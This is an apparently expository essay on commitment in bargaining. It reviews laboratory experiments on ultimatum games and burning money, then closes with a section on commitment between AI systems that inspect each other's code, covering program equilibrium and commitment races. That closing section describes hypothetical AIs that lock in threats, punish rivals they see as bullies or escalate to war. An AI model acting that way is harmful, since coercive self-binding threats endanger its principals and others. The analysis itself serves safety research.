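Both results leave the stronger player 6 euros better off than a breakdown would, so they are more alike than they look. The actual proposers offered about 40% of the money, so they tried to keep about 7.2 euros, 5.2 more than a breakdown would give them. By this measure, the responders who committed were at least as demanding as the proposers.

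If so, modesty can't be the whole reason for the extra agreements. A simpler cause may be that proposers in the ultimatum game have to guess how little a stranger will accept, and some guess too low. A responder who commits also tells the proposer the least they will accept. To separate the two effects, researchers would need a version in which responders could announce a minimum that didn't bind them.

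The second explanation is a concern for equal opportunity, measured by how many different results each player can bring about. The proposer in an ultimatum game can choose among about a dozen offers, while the responder can only accept or reject, and may want a larger share as compensation. If both have committed to 6 euros, each can only complete the even split or cause a breakdown, so neither has reason to want compensation. Chlaß and Miettinen tested this with a questionnaire on moral reasoning. Responders who reasoned in terms of equal rights insisted on larger shares in the ultimatum game. But proposers who reasoned this way also began by demanding more for themselves, which doesn't fit the theory well, though the effect on proposers had disappeared by the last round.

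### Learning not to look

Schelling argued in his essay that a bargainer can gain by being unreachable. In *Learning to Make Strategic Moves*, Poulsen (2007) tested a similar tactic with 254 participants in Copenhagen. In each of 15 rounds, player A demanded part of 100 points, and then player B made a demand. If the demands added up to more than 100, both got nothing.

If B sees A's demand first, A can ask for 99, because B does best by taking what is left. If B can't see it, A has to worry that B will ask for half, and Poulsen expected both to ask for 50. B can therefore gain by refusing to look, but only if A knows about the refusal. In one version, B decided in advance whether to look, and A learned of the decision. In another, B decided in advance, but A never found out. In a third, B decided after A had made the demand. In theory, B should refuse to look only in the first version.

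More than 60% of B players in that version looked at the start, but fewer than 15% did by the end. In the other two versions, where looking is the right choice, more than 80% looked on average. Poulsen suggests that people come to the laboratory with the habit of treating information as useful and need time to unlearn it.

| Average points | A's demand | A's earnings | B's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
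| B openly refuses to look | 49.6 | 46.1 | 46.3 |
| B openly looks | 63.3 | 45.9 | 31.2 |
| B secretly refuses to look | 59.9 | 23.8 | 21.4 |
| B secretly looks | 59.9 | 46.6 | 33.7 |

B players who openly refused to look at A's demand earned 15 points more than those who openly looked, without reducing A's earnings, because 93% of these pairs agreed, compared with 76% when B openly looked. Since the B players chose for themselves whether to look, the two groups may have differed in other ways. But in a fourth version, where B always saw A's demand, B earned only 34.6 points, so most of the gain seems to come from the refusal itself. B did worst by refusing secretly, because A still asked for about 60 points, B asked for about half, and the demands usually clashed.

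The A players showed almost no resentment. They demanded more than 50 after only 5 of the 382 open refusals. Poulsen points out that refusing to look takes away A's advantage without giving B more than half, so A has little reason to feel cheated.

People may learn faster when a commitment helps both sides. Poulsen describes a 2005 experiment by James Andreoni in which sellers could promise dissatisfied buyers their money back. In theory, sellers should make the promise because buyers who trust them will pay more. Most sellers learned to do so, and each buyer and seller together earned significantly more.

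Poulsen also reports on a 2004 experiment by John Morgan and Felix Várdy, who varied what a follower had to pay to see a leader's move. In one theoretical equilibrium, any such cost makes the leader's commitment worthless, but in another both sides randomise and the leader keeps most of the advantage. Followers looked less often as the cost rose, but leaders kept their advantage when the cost was low. The players' overall behaviour still didn't match the randomised equilibrium. The experiment suggests that commitment can remain an advantage when there is a small cost to looking, but it doesn't confirm the theory's explanation.

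### Delegates and partial commitments

In 2001 Chaim Fershtman and Uri Gneezy published an ultimatum experiment in which some players bargained through a delegate. A responder could promise to pay the delegate only if the delegate brought back nearly all the money. If the proposer can see this contract, theory predicts that the proposer will offer that much, because the delegate has no reason to accept less.

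Poulsen reports that having a delegate raised the responder's share from 39.2% to 48.8% and cut the proposer's from 49.2% to 39.4%. Here the responder's gain did come from the proposer, since the two together kept 88% of the money either way. But the responders again settled for about half. They rewarded their delegates for bringing back more, but none chose the extreme contract that is optimal in theory.

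Proposers also gained from having delegates, though theory predicts no benefit because a proposer can already make a final offer. Fershtman and Gneezy concluded that the delegate served as a hostage. Many responders were reluctant to reject a mean offer because doing so would also leave the delegate unpaid. A responder's sense of fairness toward the delegate can therefore protect a greedy bargainer.

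Fairness also shapes how people react to a commitment. In a 2006 experiment by Poulsen and Tan, the responder set a binding minimum while the proposer decided whether to look at it. A selfish proposer should look and offer exactly the minimum. Many proposers instead chose not to look and offered half. Many who did look refused to give up most of the money, even when the responder had demanded the maximum allowed. Responders asked for more when proposers could look, but the increase was much smaller than theory predicted.

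In an experiment by Chen, Wang and Zong (2024), summarised by Chlaß and Miettinen, responders chose how firmly to commit. Each responder announced a minimum acceptable offer and a cost they would pay for accepting less. Suppose the minimum is 6 euros and the cost is 4. An offer of 5 would leave the responder with 1 euro after paying the cost, which is better than nothing, so the proposer needs to offer only a little over 4. If the cost is 6 or more, the responder will never accept less than the minimum. A responder who doesn't back down never pays the cost, so a selfish one should set it high. Proposers conceded more to fully binding demands, but many responders chose partial commitments, which gave them less leverage.

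### Threats without a commitment

A threat can influence people even if nothing binds the person who makes it. In *Can Cheap Talk Deter?*, Tingley and Walter (2011) had participants play a game in which a defender faced a series of challengers. Some defenders gained by fighting and others preferred to give way, but challengers didn't know which kind they faced. Each challenger could see how the defender had treated earlier ones.

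In one version, the defender could send each challenger a message threatening to fight, which cost nothing and which no later challenger would see. Every defender has a reason to send such a threat, so in theory the challenger learns nothing from it and nobody's behaviour changes. Defenders nearly always sent one when they could. But in the early rounds, challengers who received a threat were more likely to back down, and defenders who had sent one were more likely to fight.

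Defenders couldn't have been protecting a reputation for keeping their word, since nobody else would know what they had said. They may have felt bound by their word anyway, which would make a bare threat slightly harder to revoke. The effect was clear only early on. Tingley and Walter cite other experiments on bargaining between opponents in which costless messages had little or no lasting effect.

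Heinicke, Mill and Orzen (2024), in *Bargaining Under the Threat of a Nuclear Option*, studied a more destructive threat. They recruited 742 online workers in the United States to divide 100 tokens in pairs, with one minute to exchange proposals. Pairs could not split the tokens equally. The payoffs from a breakdown varied from round to round and sometimes added up to more than 100, in which case the pair would do better not to agree.

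In the "nuclear" versions, if the talks broke down, player B could, but did not have to, cut A's payoff to zero and B's own to 9 tokens. In one version this option was always available, and in another B had to switch it on first. If B switched it on during the talks, a red frame flashed on A's screen. A player who cares only about money would never use the option, so it should make no difference if both players are selfish and know it.

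B players used the option after roughly one breakdown in ten, and 85% never used it. Even this rare use frightened A players, who on average expected it to happen more often than it did. When B switched the option on, A's offers rose by about 8 tokens. B also got better terms, on average, in the deals they reached. Yet B's overall earnings didn't improve, and A earned about 2.5 tokens less than in the version without the option. Many of the extra agreements came in rounds where a breakdown would have paid the pair as much or more, and a few B players destroyed their own earnings as well as A's.

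The results depended on who had more to lose. In rounds where an ordinary breakdown would give A 60 tokens and B 30, using the option would cost A 60 and B only 21. In these rounds, B earned 6.7 tokens more when the option came with a switch than when there was no option, and A earned 9.8 less. When the breakdown payoffs were reversed, the option did not help B.

The most common reasons B players gave for using the option were retaliation (29%), curiosity (26%) and anger (22%). Only 12% said they wanted to end up ahead of A. Heinicke and colleagues conclude that making such threats doesn't generally benefit the player who makes them. Their result doesn't show what would happen if B were bound to carry out the threats. A binding threat would be more frightening, but 29% of the negotiations in the nuclear versions broke down. Unless the commitment prevented most of those breakdowns, it would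 destroy far more than the B players did by choice.

### Deadlock

When both players in the Jena experiment could commit, incompatible demands became rarer with practice, and agreement became about 2 percentage points more likely with each round until almost every pair agreed. Responders also demanded about a third of a euro less than when only they could commit, as if to guard against incompatible demands. In Chen, Wang and Zong's experiment, responders showed no such caution and committed in the same way whether or not they had learned of the proposer's commitment.

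The Jena result is weak evidence against Ellingsen and Miettinen's prediction of frequent breakdown, because that prediction depends on commitments sometimes failing, and none failed in Jena. The students also had an obvious target in the even split of 12 euros.

In an experiment published in 2015, Matthew Embrey, Guillaume Fréchette and Steven Lehrer tested Abreu and Gul's model by introducing computer players that would never accept less than a fixed demand. Participants imitated the computers, as the model predicts, but they made aggressive demands too often and took longer to agree than predicted.

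A commitment can also cause negotiations to break down by giving away leverage. In Hoffmann, Mihm and Weimann (2014), *To Commit or not to Commit?*, pairs of players negotiated over whether both would pay towards something that benefited them both, each knowing only their own costs. In half the sessions, the rules obliged one player to contribute whatever happened. Theory predicts fewer agreements in these sessions, because the committed player has nothing left to withhold and gains less from a deal. In the simplest version, the commitment reduced the agreement rate from 72% to 36%. The gap narrowed and was no longer statistically significant when players could still choose to contribute after the talks failed, but it widened again when they could also chat beforehand.

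### Small stakes and student subjects

Many of these participants were students, but non-students also make limited use of commitment. For *Information-Signaling in Pre-Trial Bargaining*, Guerra, Lavie and Turrini (2025) recruited 2,041 people who matched the British population in age, sex and ethnicity. Each played one side of a legal dispute over a faulty phone against a computer programmed to make rational choices. The seller knew whether a trial would award the buyer 50 or 150 points, and offered a settlement. In some versions, the seller could promise to also pay a research fund the amount of the award if the buyer refused and went to trial. The promise costs less for a seller with a strong case, who would owe the fund only 50 points, so in theory it makes a low offer more believable.

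In equilibrium, buyers should accept an offer of 20 points 68% of the time with the promise and 38% without it. Human buyers accepted 19.4% of these offers with the promise and 13.9% without it. Among human sellers, 32% of those with a strong case made the promise, compared with 24% of those with a weak one.

The sellers with strong cases who made the promise also tended to make it with offers that were too high. They offered 52 points on average, but against this computer the promise helps only with offers of about 30 or less. With an offer of 50, it raises the chance of acceptance from 46% to 75%, but the seller then loses 130 points instead of 80 if the offer is refused, so the expected loss rises from about 66 points to 70. These mistakes suggest that people find it hard to judge when a commitment is useful, even against a computer, where fairness matters little.

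The small stakes are a harder problem to get around. A Jena student who turned down an offer out of spite lost 4 euros, whereas members of a union that rejects a poor wage offer may lose weeks of pay. If people are less willing to reject offers out of spite when they stand to lose more, an ambitious commitment could work better outside the laboratory than in it. Heinicke and colleagues expect larger losses to make people less willing to use a nuclear option, but also to make each use more harmful, so the overall effect could go either way.

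Real bargainers may also lack an obvious equal split. In a house sale, neither side knows the other's limit, so a buyer who commits to a low price may not look greedy. In most of these experiments, the researchers also gave participants a ready-made commitment that nobody could renegotiate. Poulsen did this deliberately, to learn whether people would use an opportunity to commit, so his experiment can't show whether they would have thought of creating one.

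## Laboratory tests of burning money

In most of the experiments above, a commitment limited what a player could later accept. Burning money leaves a player's later options unchanged, so it can help only through what the other player infers from seeing them destroy part of their own payoff.

### A sacrifice that nobody has to make

Suppose Aruna and Mohan must each choose a restaurant for dinner without talking beforehand. She prefers the Italian restaurant and he prefers the Thai one, but both would rather eat together than apart. Game theorists call this a battle of the sexes.

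| | Mohan goes to the Italian | Mohan goes to the Thai |
|---|---|---|
| **Aruna goes to the Italian** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Aruna goes to the Thai** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Eating together at either restaurant is an equilibrium. In a third equilibrium, each person goes to their own favourite 75% of the time, so they miss each other 62.5% of the time and each has an expected payoff of 0.75.

Now let Aruna burn 1 in front of Mohan before they choose. Eric van Damme in 1989 and Ben-Porath and Dekel (1992), in *Signaling Future Actions and the Potential for Sacrifice*, independently worked out what should follow:

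1. If Aruna burns 1 and then goes to the Thai restaurant, she gets 0 at best. Without burning, she can average 0.75 whatever Mohan does, by going to the Italian restaurant a quarter of the time. So burning makes sense only if she is going to the Italian restaurant.
2. Mohan works this out. When he sees her burn, he goes to the Italian restaurant too, and she gets 2.
3. Suppose she doesn't burn. The Thai restaurant could give her 1 at most, and she could have had 2 by burning. So she must again be going to the Italian restaurant, hoping for 3.
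4. Mohan works this out as well and joins her. Aruna gets 3 without burning anything.

This reasoning is called forward induction. The first two steps apply it to a real sacrifice, and the last two apply it to one that Aruna could have made but didn't.

The argument works if the amount she can burn is between 0.25 and 2. If it is less, she might burn it and still settle for the Thai restaurant. If it is more, burning it would leave her less than the 1 she can get at the Thai restaurant, so Mohan could infer nothing from her decision not to burn it.

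Ben-Porath and Dekel prove more generally that if one player can burn money in small enough units, she gets the result she likes best, provided that it is her only favourite and the other player would lose by departing from it. She may need several amounts to choose from. In one of their games, two players get 90 each if they coordinate on one action, 72 each if they coordinate on another, and nothing if they fail. A player can average 40 by randomising, so she must burn at least 32 to prove that she is aiming for 90. That would leave her with at most 58, which is less than 72, so if she burns nothing, she may still be aiming for 72.

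Suppose she can burn either 33 or 16. Burning 33 would leave her with only 39 from the worse result, so it shows that she is aiming for the better one and secures her 57. Burning 16 would leave her with 56 from the worse result, less than the 57 she could secure by burning 33, so it also shows that she is aiming for the better one and secures her 74. That is more than the 72 she would get from the worse result without burning anything, so she must be aiming for the better result, 90, even when she burns nothing.

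### Where the argument asks too much

The last two steps require Mohan to interpret the fact that Aruna did not burn money. He has to believe that she considered burning, expected him to understand it, and decided against it because she was confident of something better. She has to believe that he will reason this way.

The argument also undermines itself, as van Damme (1991) admitted in *Refinements of Nash equilibrium*. If it is right, a player who understands it never burns anything. So when Mohan sees Aruna burn 1, he should conclude that she hasn't followed the argument, and he has no clear reason to give way. But her decision not to burn was informative only because he would have given way if she had burned 1. Stability, a strict standard for equilibria, still selects the result in which she gets 3, but it doesn't require Mohan to give way after a burn.

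Ben-Porath and Dekel mention a simpler doubt from the economist Ariel Rubinstein, who observed that people do not see burning money as relevant to the game they are about to play.

The advantage also depends on only one player being able to burn money. If Aruna burns first and Mohan can burn afterwards, he is in the position she held in the original argument, however much she burned, so the last player able to burn is the strongest. Van Damme found that if both can burn at the same moment, every stable outcome of the battle of the sexes involves some burning, whereas none is burned when only one player has the option.

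Ben-Porath and Dekel contrast signals about what a player intends to do with signals about what a player is like. A government that mobilises troops to show how much it values an ally reveals a fact about itself, and its rival can't change that fact by making a sacrifice of its own. The rival can more easily challenge an intention, because the player can still change it.

### Turning down a sure payment

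Experimenters first tested an easier version of the inference. Suppose Aruna can take a guaranteed payoff of 2 instead of playing. If she turns it down, she can't be planning to go to the Thai restaurant, where she would get at most 1. Mohan needs only one step of reasoning to see this, and he is drawing the inference from a payoff she has actually given up.

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1993), in *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games*, found only limited support for this. The outside option changed how people played, but partly because offering it to one player made that player stand out. That player's preferred result became a focal point, a result people expect because something draws attention to it. When a later experiment removed another possible motive, the wish to reward the player for giving up the payment, the focal point became even stronger.

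In 2016 Piotr Evdokimov and Aldo Rustichini asked players in a similar game to explain their reasoning. Many first movers understood that turning down the payment could work as a signal but doubted that the other player would understand it. Such doubt is a good reason for caution because Aruna, in the example, should refuse the certain 2 only if she thinks Mohan is at least two thirds likely to join her.

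Forward induction predicts play less well when a safer equilibrium competes with it. In *An Experiment on Forward versus Backward Induction*, Balkenborg and Nagel (2015) used a game with an outside option in which forward induction pointed to one equilibrium. Another equilibrium stood out and was less risky for players unsure what the others would do, and it fitted the data much better.

### Avoiding losses

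People may also respond to a sacrifice because they expect others to avoid losing money. Suppose each member of a group earns 5 if everyone makes little effort and 10 if everyone makes a lot. If each member must pay 6 to take part, making little effort guarantees a loss. Members may then expect one another to work hard, even though the fee is compulsory and so is no evidence of anyone's intentions.

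In *Loss-avoidance and forward induction in experimental coordination games*, Cachon and Camerer (1996) tested this with a fee that made the players' initial, inefficient results unprofitable. Coordination improved when the fee was optional, as forward induction would predict, but it also improved when everyone had to pay. If the fee had only been optional, researchers would have attributed to forward induction an effect that loss avoidance alone could produce.

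Loss avoidance did not explain everything, however. In a harder version of the game, in which the group's lowest effort determined everyone's earnings, a compulsory fee was not enough to start the group on a better result. Players also needed to know that the others had chosen to pay.

### Moving first

*Burning money and (pseudo) first-mover advantages* (Huck and Müller, 2005) reports the first direct test of burning money in a battle of the sexes. The player who could burn money gained an advantage when players saw the game as a sequence of moves, but not when they saw it as a table of complete plans. In the sequential version, that player burned money only about 6% of the time.

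The second result may be only weak evidence for the theory's prediction that a player can win without burning anything, although Blume, Kriss and Weber (2016) count it as support in *Pre-Play Communication with Forgone Costly Messages*. Huck and Müller found a similar advantage when the first player merely chose between two identical games, a choice that could reveal nothing about the player's intentions. The players seem to have treated moving first as a reason to get one's way, much as the participants in the Barcelona entry experiment did.

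A 2013 study by Adrian Beck and colleagues also found that being able to burn money did not raise players' payoffs in an experimental market for expert services, whether or not they burned any.

### Deliberate and accidental burning

In 2019 Michał Król and Magdalena Ewa Król published an experiment that separated the effect of moving first from the effect of a deliberate sacrifice. They recruited 96 students in Wrocław, Poland, and replaced the usual table of payoffs with pictures. Two players each chose a large or a small set of shapes, and each shape was worth a point. If they chose different sets, each got everything in their own. If they chose the same set, they divided it by shape. Everyone practised for 16 rounds before the first mover gained the ability to burn a point. In one version, the payoffs were:

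| Choices | First mover, no burning | First mover, after burning | Other player |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mover large, other small | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| First mover small, other large | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Both large | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Both small | 3 | 2 | 1 |

A first mover who doesn't burn is certain of at least 3 points. Burning therefore makes sense only for someone who expects to get the large set alone, and the other player should respond by choosing the small one.

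Half the students played a control version in which the first mover pressed one of two keys without knowing which would burn the point, because the researchers had tossed a coin to decide. The other player could see whether the point had been burned but could not infer any intention from it.

First movers who could choose whether to burn money did so in 37.5% of rounds. They got the large set alone in 38% of the rounds in which they burned money and 12% of those in which they didn't. Burning also made the other player less likely to choose the large set. Both effects were significantly weaker when a coin flip decided whether money was burned. First movers in the control version did no better than players who had moved simultaneously during practice, so moving first gave them no advantage by itself.

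The control version is also evidence against loss avoidance as an explanation. An accidental burn reduced the first mover's payoffs as much as a deliberate one, so a player who was only predicting which losses the first mover would avoid should have reacted the same way to both.

The Króls tracked the eye movements of 16 students to see whether they were thinking about what the first mover had given up. The second player could find out whether the point was gone only by looking at the version of the game that had not been selected. Second players looked in 62.5% of rounds when the first mover chose the version and in 14.1% when it was chosen at random. In the rounds where they looked at a deliberate choice, the first mover got the large set alone 69% of the time after burning (9 of 13 rounds) and 4% of the time otherwise (1 of 27). The difference is striking, but it is based on few rounds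 and only eight second players.

Burning worked as a signal, but first movers gained less from it than they gave up. The frequencies imply that those who burned got between 0.3 and 0.9 points more from the game than those who didn't, before subtracting the 1 point they burned. A smaller sacrifice might have been worthwhile if it had been equally convincing. First movers roughly recovered the point, or did better, against the few second players whom the eye tracker recorded looking, so the main problem may have been that others did not notice or understand the burning.

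First movers gained little from having the option to burn when they didn't use it. In 50% of the rounds in which they chose not to burn, they ended up with the small set while the other player took the large one. They did better than in the control version, where this happened in 61% of rounds when no point was burned, but worse than in the practice rounds, where nobody could burn and it happened 41% of the time. Some players may have read a decision not to burn as a sign that the first mover would give way, which is the opposite of what step 3 of the theory requires.

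The Króls attribute the frequent burning to their pictures and training, which made the game easier to understand. This is plausible given Huck and Müller's results, but every student saw the same pictures and received the same training. First movers also started from a weaker position than in the usual battle of the sexes, which gave them more reason to try something costly. The experiment can show that deliberate burning affected the other player, but not why these students burned so much more often than Huck and Müller's.

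### Paying to send a message

Burning money is easier to understand if the player can also state an intention. Blume and colleagues tested paid messages in a stag hunt, a game in which two people do best by taking a risk together. Each player chose a safe action worth 800 units or a risky one worth 1,000 if the other player chose it too and nothing otherwise. Before choosing, both players could send a message naming either action, at a cost that varied between groups. The 250 participants each played 40 rounds with changing partners.

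| Cost of a message | Sent a message naming the risky action | Chose the risky action | Chose it when neither player had sent a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages allowed | – | 42% | 42% |
| Free | 89% | 87% | Too few cases |
| 10 units | 24% | 83% | 76% |
| 100 units | 11% | 76% | 72% |
| 300 units | 5% | 28% | 22.5% |

A charge of ten units, worth less than half a US cent, cut the use of messages by almost three quarters. Cooperation hardly fell, because most players took the risk of cooperating even when neither had paid to send a message.

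The step-by-step reasoning from the restaurant game yields no prediction here because both players could pay. Blume and colleagues use a version of forward induction that starts from what players expect of each other. Suppose both expect to play safe without sending messages. If one then pays 100 units for a message, she must hope to earn more than 900 from the game, which only the risky action can give her. The other player should then take the risk too, so the expectation of playing safe can't last. If both already expect to take the risk, neither has a reason to pay. A message costing 300 units can't work this way because it could gain a player at most 200.

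Cooperation was low at 300 units even though those players saw the same message buttons, which also makes it less likely that the messages worked simply as a focal point. The difference between reasonable and unreasonable prices appeared in the first round, so players didn't need to learn it by experience. Results still varied between sessions, in which the same people kept meeting one another. Players in one of the three sessions without messages ended up cooperating 85% of the time, while those in one of the seven sessions with a price of 100 units ended up cooperating only 35% of the time.

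The statement of intent may matter as much as the money. In another experiment that Blume and colleagues describe, players could send each other a smile before a coordination game. When smiles cost money, players sent them less than 1% of the time.

### Leverage or coordination?

In Chicken, a driver who swerves because the other has no steering wheel does worse than in the mixed equilibrium, but in the restaurant game Mohan does better by giving way. He gets 1, compared with 0.75 when both players randomise, because he no longer risks eating alone. Burning money can therefore work without threatening anyone with a loss, by settling which of two acceptable results both players expect. It may still favour the player who burns, since Mohan would have got 3 at the Thai restaurant.

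The experiments support burning money much more strongly as a way to coordinate than as a way to win a larger share. The option to pay for a message worked best in the stag hunt, where the players wanted the same result and one player's silence did not look like a concession to the other. In the battle of the sexes, where the players wanted different results, the Króls provide the best evidence that a deliberate sacrifice can influence an opponent, but their first movers spent more on the sacrifice than they gained from it.

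That is some leverage, but it compares poorly with a commitment that restricts later choices. The responders in Jena who could bind themselves also gained, without having to destroy anything.

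## Commitment between AI systems that can inspect each other

A person who vows to reject a bad offer can change her mind, which is why Schelling's bargainers needed contracts, agents and audiences. Bargainers who use software may not need these, because a developer can write a response into a program before talks begin, and the program will carry it out even if doing so now hurts its owner. If the other side can read the code, it can check the commitment instead of guessing at the bargainer's resolve. This works only if the owner can't replace the program at the last minute.

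Unlike a missing steering wheel, code can also make one program's action depend on what another program is written to do.

### Programs that cooperate with their own copies

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1.

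In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), players submit programs instead of choosing actions, and each program can read the other's code. Suppose both players submit the same program: "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise, defect." The texts match, so both cooperate and get 3. A player who submits any other program faces defection and gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium, meaning a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs.

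The match has to be exact, so a stray comment in the code would end cooperation. A sturdier program cooperates only if it can find a proof, no longer than a fixed limit, that the other program will cooperate with it. In 2022 Andrew Critch and colleagues showed that two copies of this program cooperate if the limit is high enough, even though each must first prove what the other will do. If a proof of cooperation exists within the limit, both copies will find it and cooperate, which makes the proved statement true. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, a system that can prove this if-then claim can also prove that both copies cooperate.

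A more trusting program cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that the suspicious program defects against it while it cooperates, so the suspicious program gets 5 and the trusting program gets 0. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout either program produces the other, so the two must choose opposite actions. The suspicious program never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

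### Why open code does not settle the division

Tennenholtz also proved that a program equilibrium can support any feasible result that gives each player at least as much as the others could hold that player to. When two players divide a pie, this includes every split, as in Nash's demand game, so the theorem doesn't predict which split they will reach. For example, suppose both players submit a program that claims 70% for the first player and 30% for the second if the two programs match, and otherwise demands the whole pie. Neither player can gain by switching to a different program.

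Programs that read each other can still fail to agree. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two AI assistants scheduling a meeting for their owners. The first slot is worth 3 to one owner and 1 to the other, the second slot reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both owners get nothing.

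One owner may expect the other to submit a flexible program, which requests its own favourite slot but yields to any program fixed on "always my slot". The first owner then does better by submitting "always my slot". That choice is better than accepting the other's favourite if the chance of meeting a flexible program is above one third. If both owners believe the chance is that high, both submit "always my slot" and the meeting never happens. The programs can read each other perfectly, but each owner wrote theirs before seeing the other's.

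Openness may also make aggressive commitments more credible and therefore more attractive, as Macé and colleagues note in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*.

### Commitment races

In a 2019 blog post, *The Commitment Races problem*, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. He calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone who might give in and who won't retaliate, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they have a reputation to protect. Among such agents, whoever commits first can control what the others do.

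Which agent counts as moving first depends on what each one knows, so each has a reason to commit while it still knows little and before it learns what the others have done, even though all of them would benefit from thinking longer and understanding one another better. Kokotajlo calls this a commitment race.

The danger exists even if no one is greedy. In his example, two AIs each resolve to punish bullies severely, but one counts demands above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to get, and is different from the Kalai solution in Dutta's model.

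Suppose the two AIs must share 100 units of electricity, the second can use only 50, and neither gets any without a deal. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each two thirds of its maximum, which is about 67 for the first and 33 for the second. If the first AI adopts the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and the second adopts the Nash solution, they claim 117 units between them, and each sees the other as a bully and punishes it. Kokotajlo imagines such a pair meeting years after making their commitments and ending up in all-out war.

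One objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo replies that an AI could make a devastating commitment just by altering its code, might be harder to retaliate against, and might care less about its reputation. He recalls a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks what would have happened if she could have bound herself to do it. He was not certain that the problem was a big one. The incentive he describes is real for agents that yield to whatever they learn, but a capable AI might be built not to yield in this way, or might choose not to.

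### Refusing threats and choosing policies early

Nobody gains by threatening an AI that is known never to give in, just as Schelling's drivers gained nothing by threatening an officer who had already started a numbered ticket. This policy works well against plain extortion but less well in a dispute over shares, because the AI then needs a rule for telling a threat from a hard bargain. In the electricity example, two such rules conflict.

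A milder policy is to refuse an unfair demand just often enough to make it unprofitable. The second AI could accept the 67–33 split 74% of the time. The first would then average about 49.6 units, slightly less than the 50 it would get by asking for an even split. This policy loses about a quarter of the deals when the demand is unfair, while always refusing loses all of them. But once the first AI has made the demand, the second would rather accept every time and get 33 than average about 24, so it still needs a commitment to refuse.

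Updatelessness is a more general way to get one. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning about its present situation. When an ordinary driver in Chicken sees that the other car has no steering wheel, she swerves. An updateless driver asks which policy would have been best to adopt beforehand, given that others might predict it. If a policy of never swerving for drivers who remove their steering wheels would have discouraged them from doing so, she goes straight. She has no reason to avoid information, because learning about a commitment doesn't force her to give in to it.

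Kokotajlo thinks updatelessness makes the race to commit worse. Becoming updateless is like making a great many commitments at once, so an agent has a reason to do it early. Real agents can't work out every consequence of their beliefs first, so they must decide how long to think before fixing their policies.

The best policy also depends on what the agent believed at the start. With the Chicken payoffs used earlier, going straight is the better policy for a driver who is more than 80% sure that the other will swerve. Two updateless drivers who both start with that belief will crash, and neither will reconsider even after seeing that the other has no steering wheel. Updatelessness protects an agent from exploitation by those who anticipate its policy, but it doesn't ensure that two agents start with compatible expectations.

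### Conditional commitments and committing blind

The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between powerful AIs, describes a simple case in an April 2026 research agenda. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, and each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before either can check, which is the simultaneous commitment that was so destructive in earlier models.

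A natural remedy is an escape clause, under which an AI demands 60% unless the other side turns out to have made an incompatible commitment. The Center points out that an AI may reject the clause because the other side could exploit it by demanding more. Conditions work in the prisoner's dilemma because "I cooperate if you do" gives a defector nothing, but an escape clause rewards stubbornness by letting the AI back down.

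The April 2025 blog post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) argues instead that the race has no urgent deadline. An agent only has to commit before it reads or simulates the other side, and until then it can think as long as it likes. Since both sides commit without this information, neither can count on the other yielding, so each should ask for about half.

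The proposal also limits the damage when claims overlap. Suppose each side claims 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a point for every point by which its own final share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47% instead of nothing. Without this extra punishment, a side could claim 70% in the hope of meeting someone who asks for only 30%, and lose nothing by trying.

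This protection fades quickly as demands grow. If each side claimed 60% under the same rule, each would get 20%, and if each claimed two thirds, they would destroy the whole pie.

Within days, the author lowered his confidence and then reported a potentially fatal flaw. Suppose one side adds an exception: it will yield to an opponent that has irrevocably committed itself (a "rock") without knowing about the exception. The exception saves it from fights with such opponents and can't encourage anyone to become one. But if careful agents all reason this way, they will yield to anyone who commits rashly enough, and the race may begin again. A commenter replied that refusing to yield to a rock punishes the earlier decision to become one. That works only if the agent making the decision could foresee the refusal, and the author was unsure whether simpler minds could. He still thought the scheme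 could keep a small overlap from becoming a disaster.

### Safe Pareto improvements

None of these replies can guarantee compatible demands. Another approach is to reduce the harm when demands clash. A Pareto improvement makes someone better off and nobody worse off. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off as it would have been without the change, however the bargaining goes.

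*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives the example of two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each leaves the decision to a trusted negotiator, who can send the army to claim the desert or hold the army back for defence. If both claim it, they go to war. The countries could also send only their leaders to make the claim, without armies, but neither would normally do this because a country without an army would be open to invasion.

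Under the safe improvement, both countries instruct their negotiators to use only leaders and to treat a clash between leaders as if it were as bad as war. The negotiators face the same choice as before, with the same assigned payoffs, so they should make the same demands, but a clash would actually be less bad than war.

| Who claims the desert | Countries' payoffs with armies | Countries' payoffs with leaders only |
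|---|---|---|
| Both | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In the mixed equilibrium, each negotiator claims the desert a quarter of the time, so they clash one time in 16. The change raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The countries don't need to know these odds or agree on who deserves the desert, since neither is worse off in any row of the table.

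The scheme requires each country's instruction to be binding and visible, and to apply only if the other country gives the matching instruction. Otherwise a country could send its army against an undefended neighbour and get 5 while the neighbour lost 5. The negotiators must also ignore options that are always worse than some alternative and play games with the same structure in the same way.

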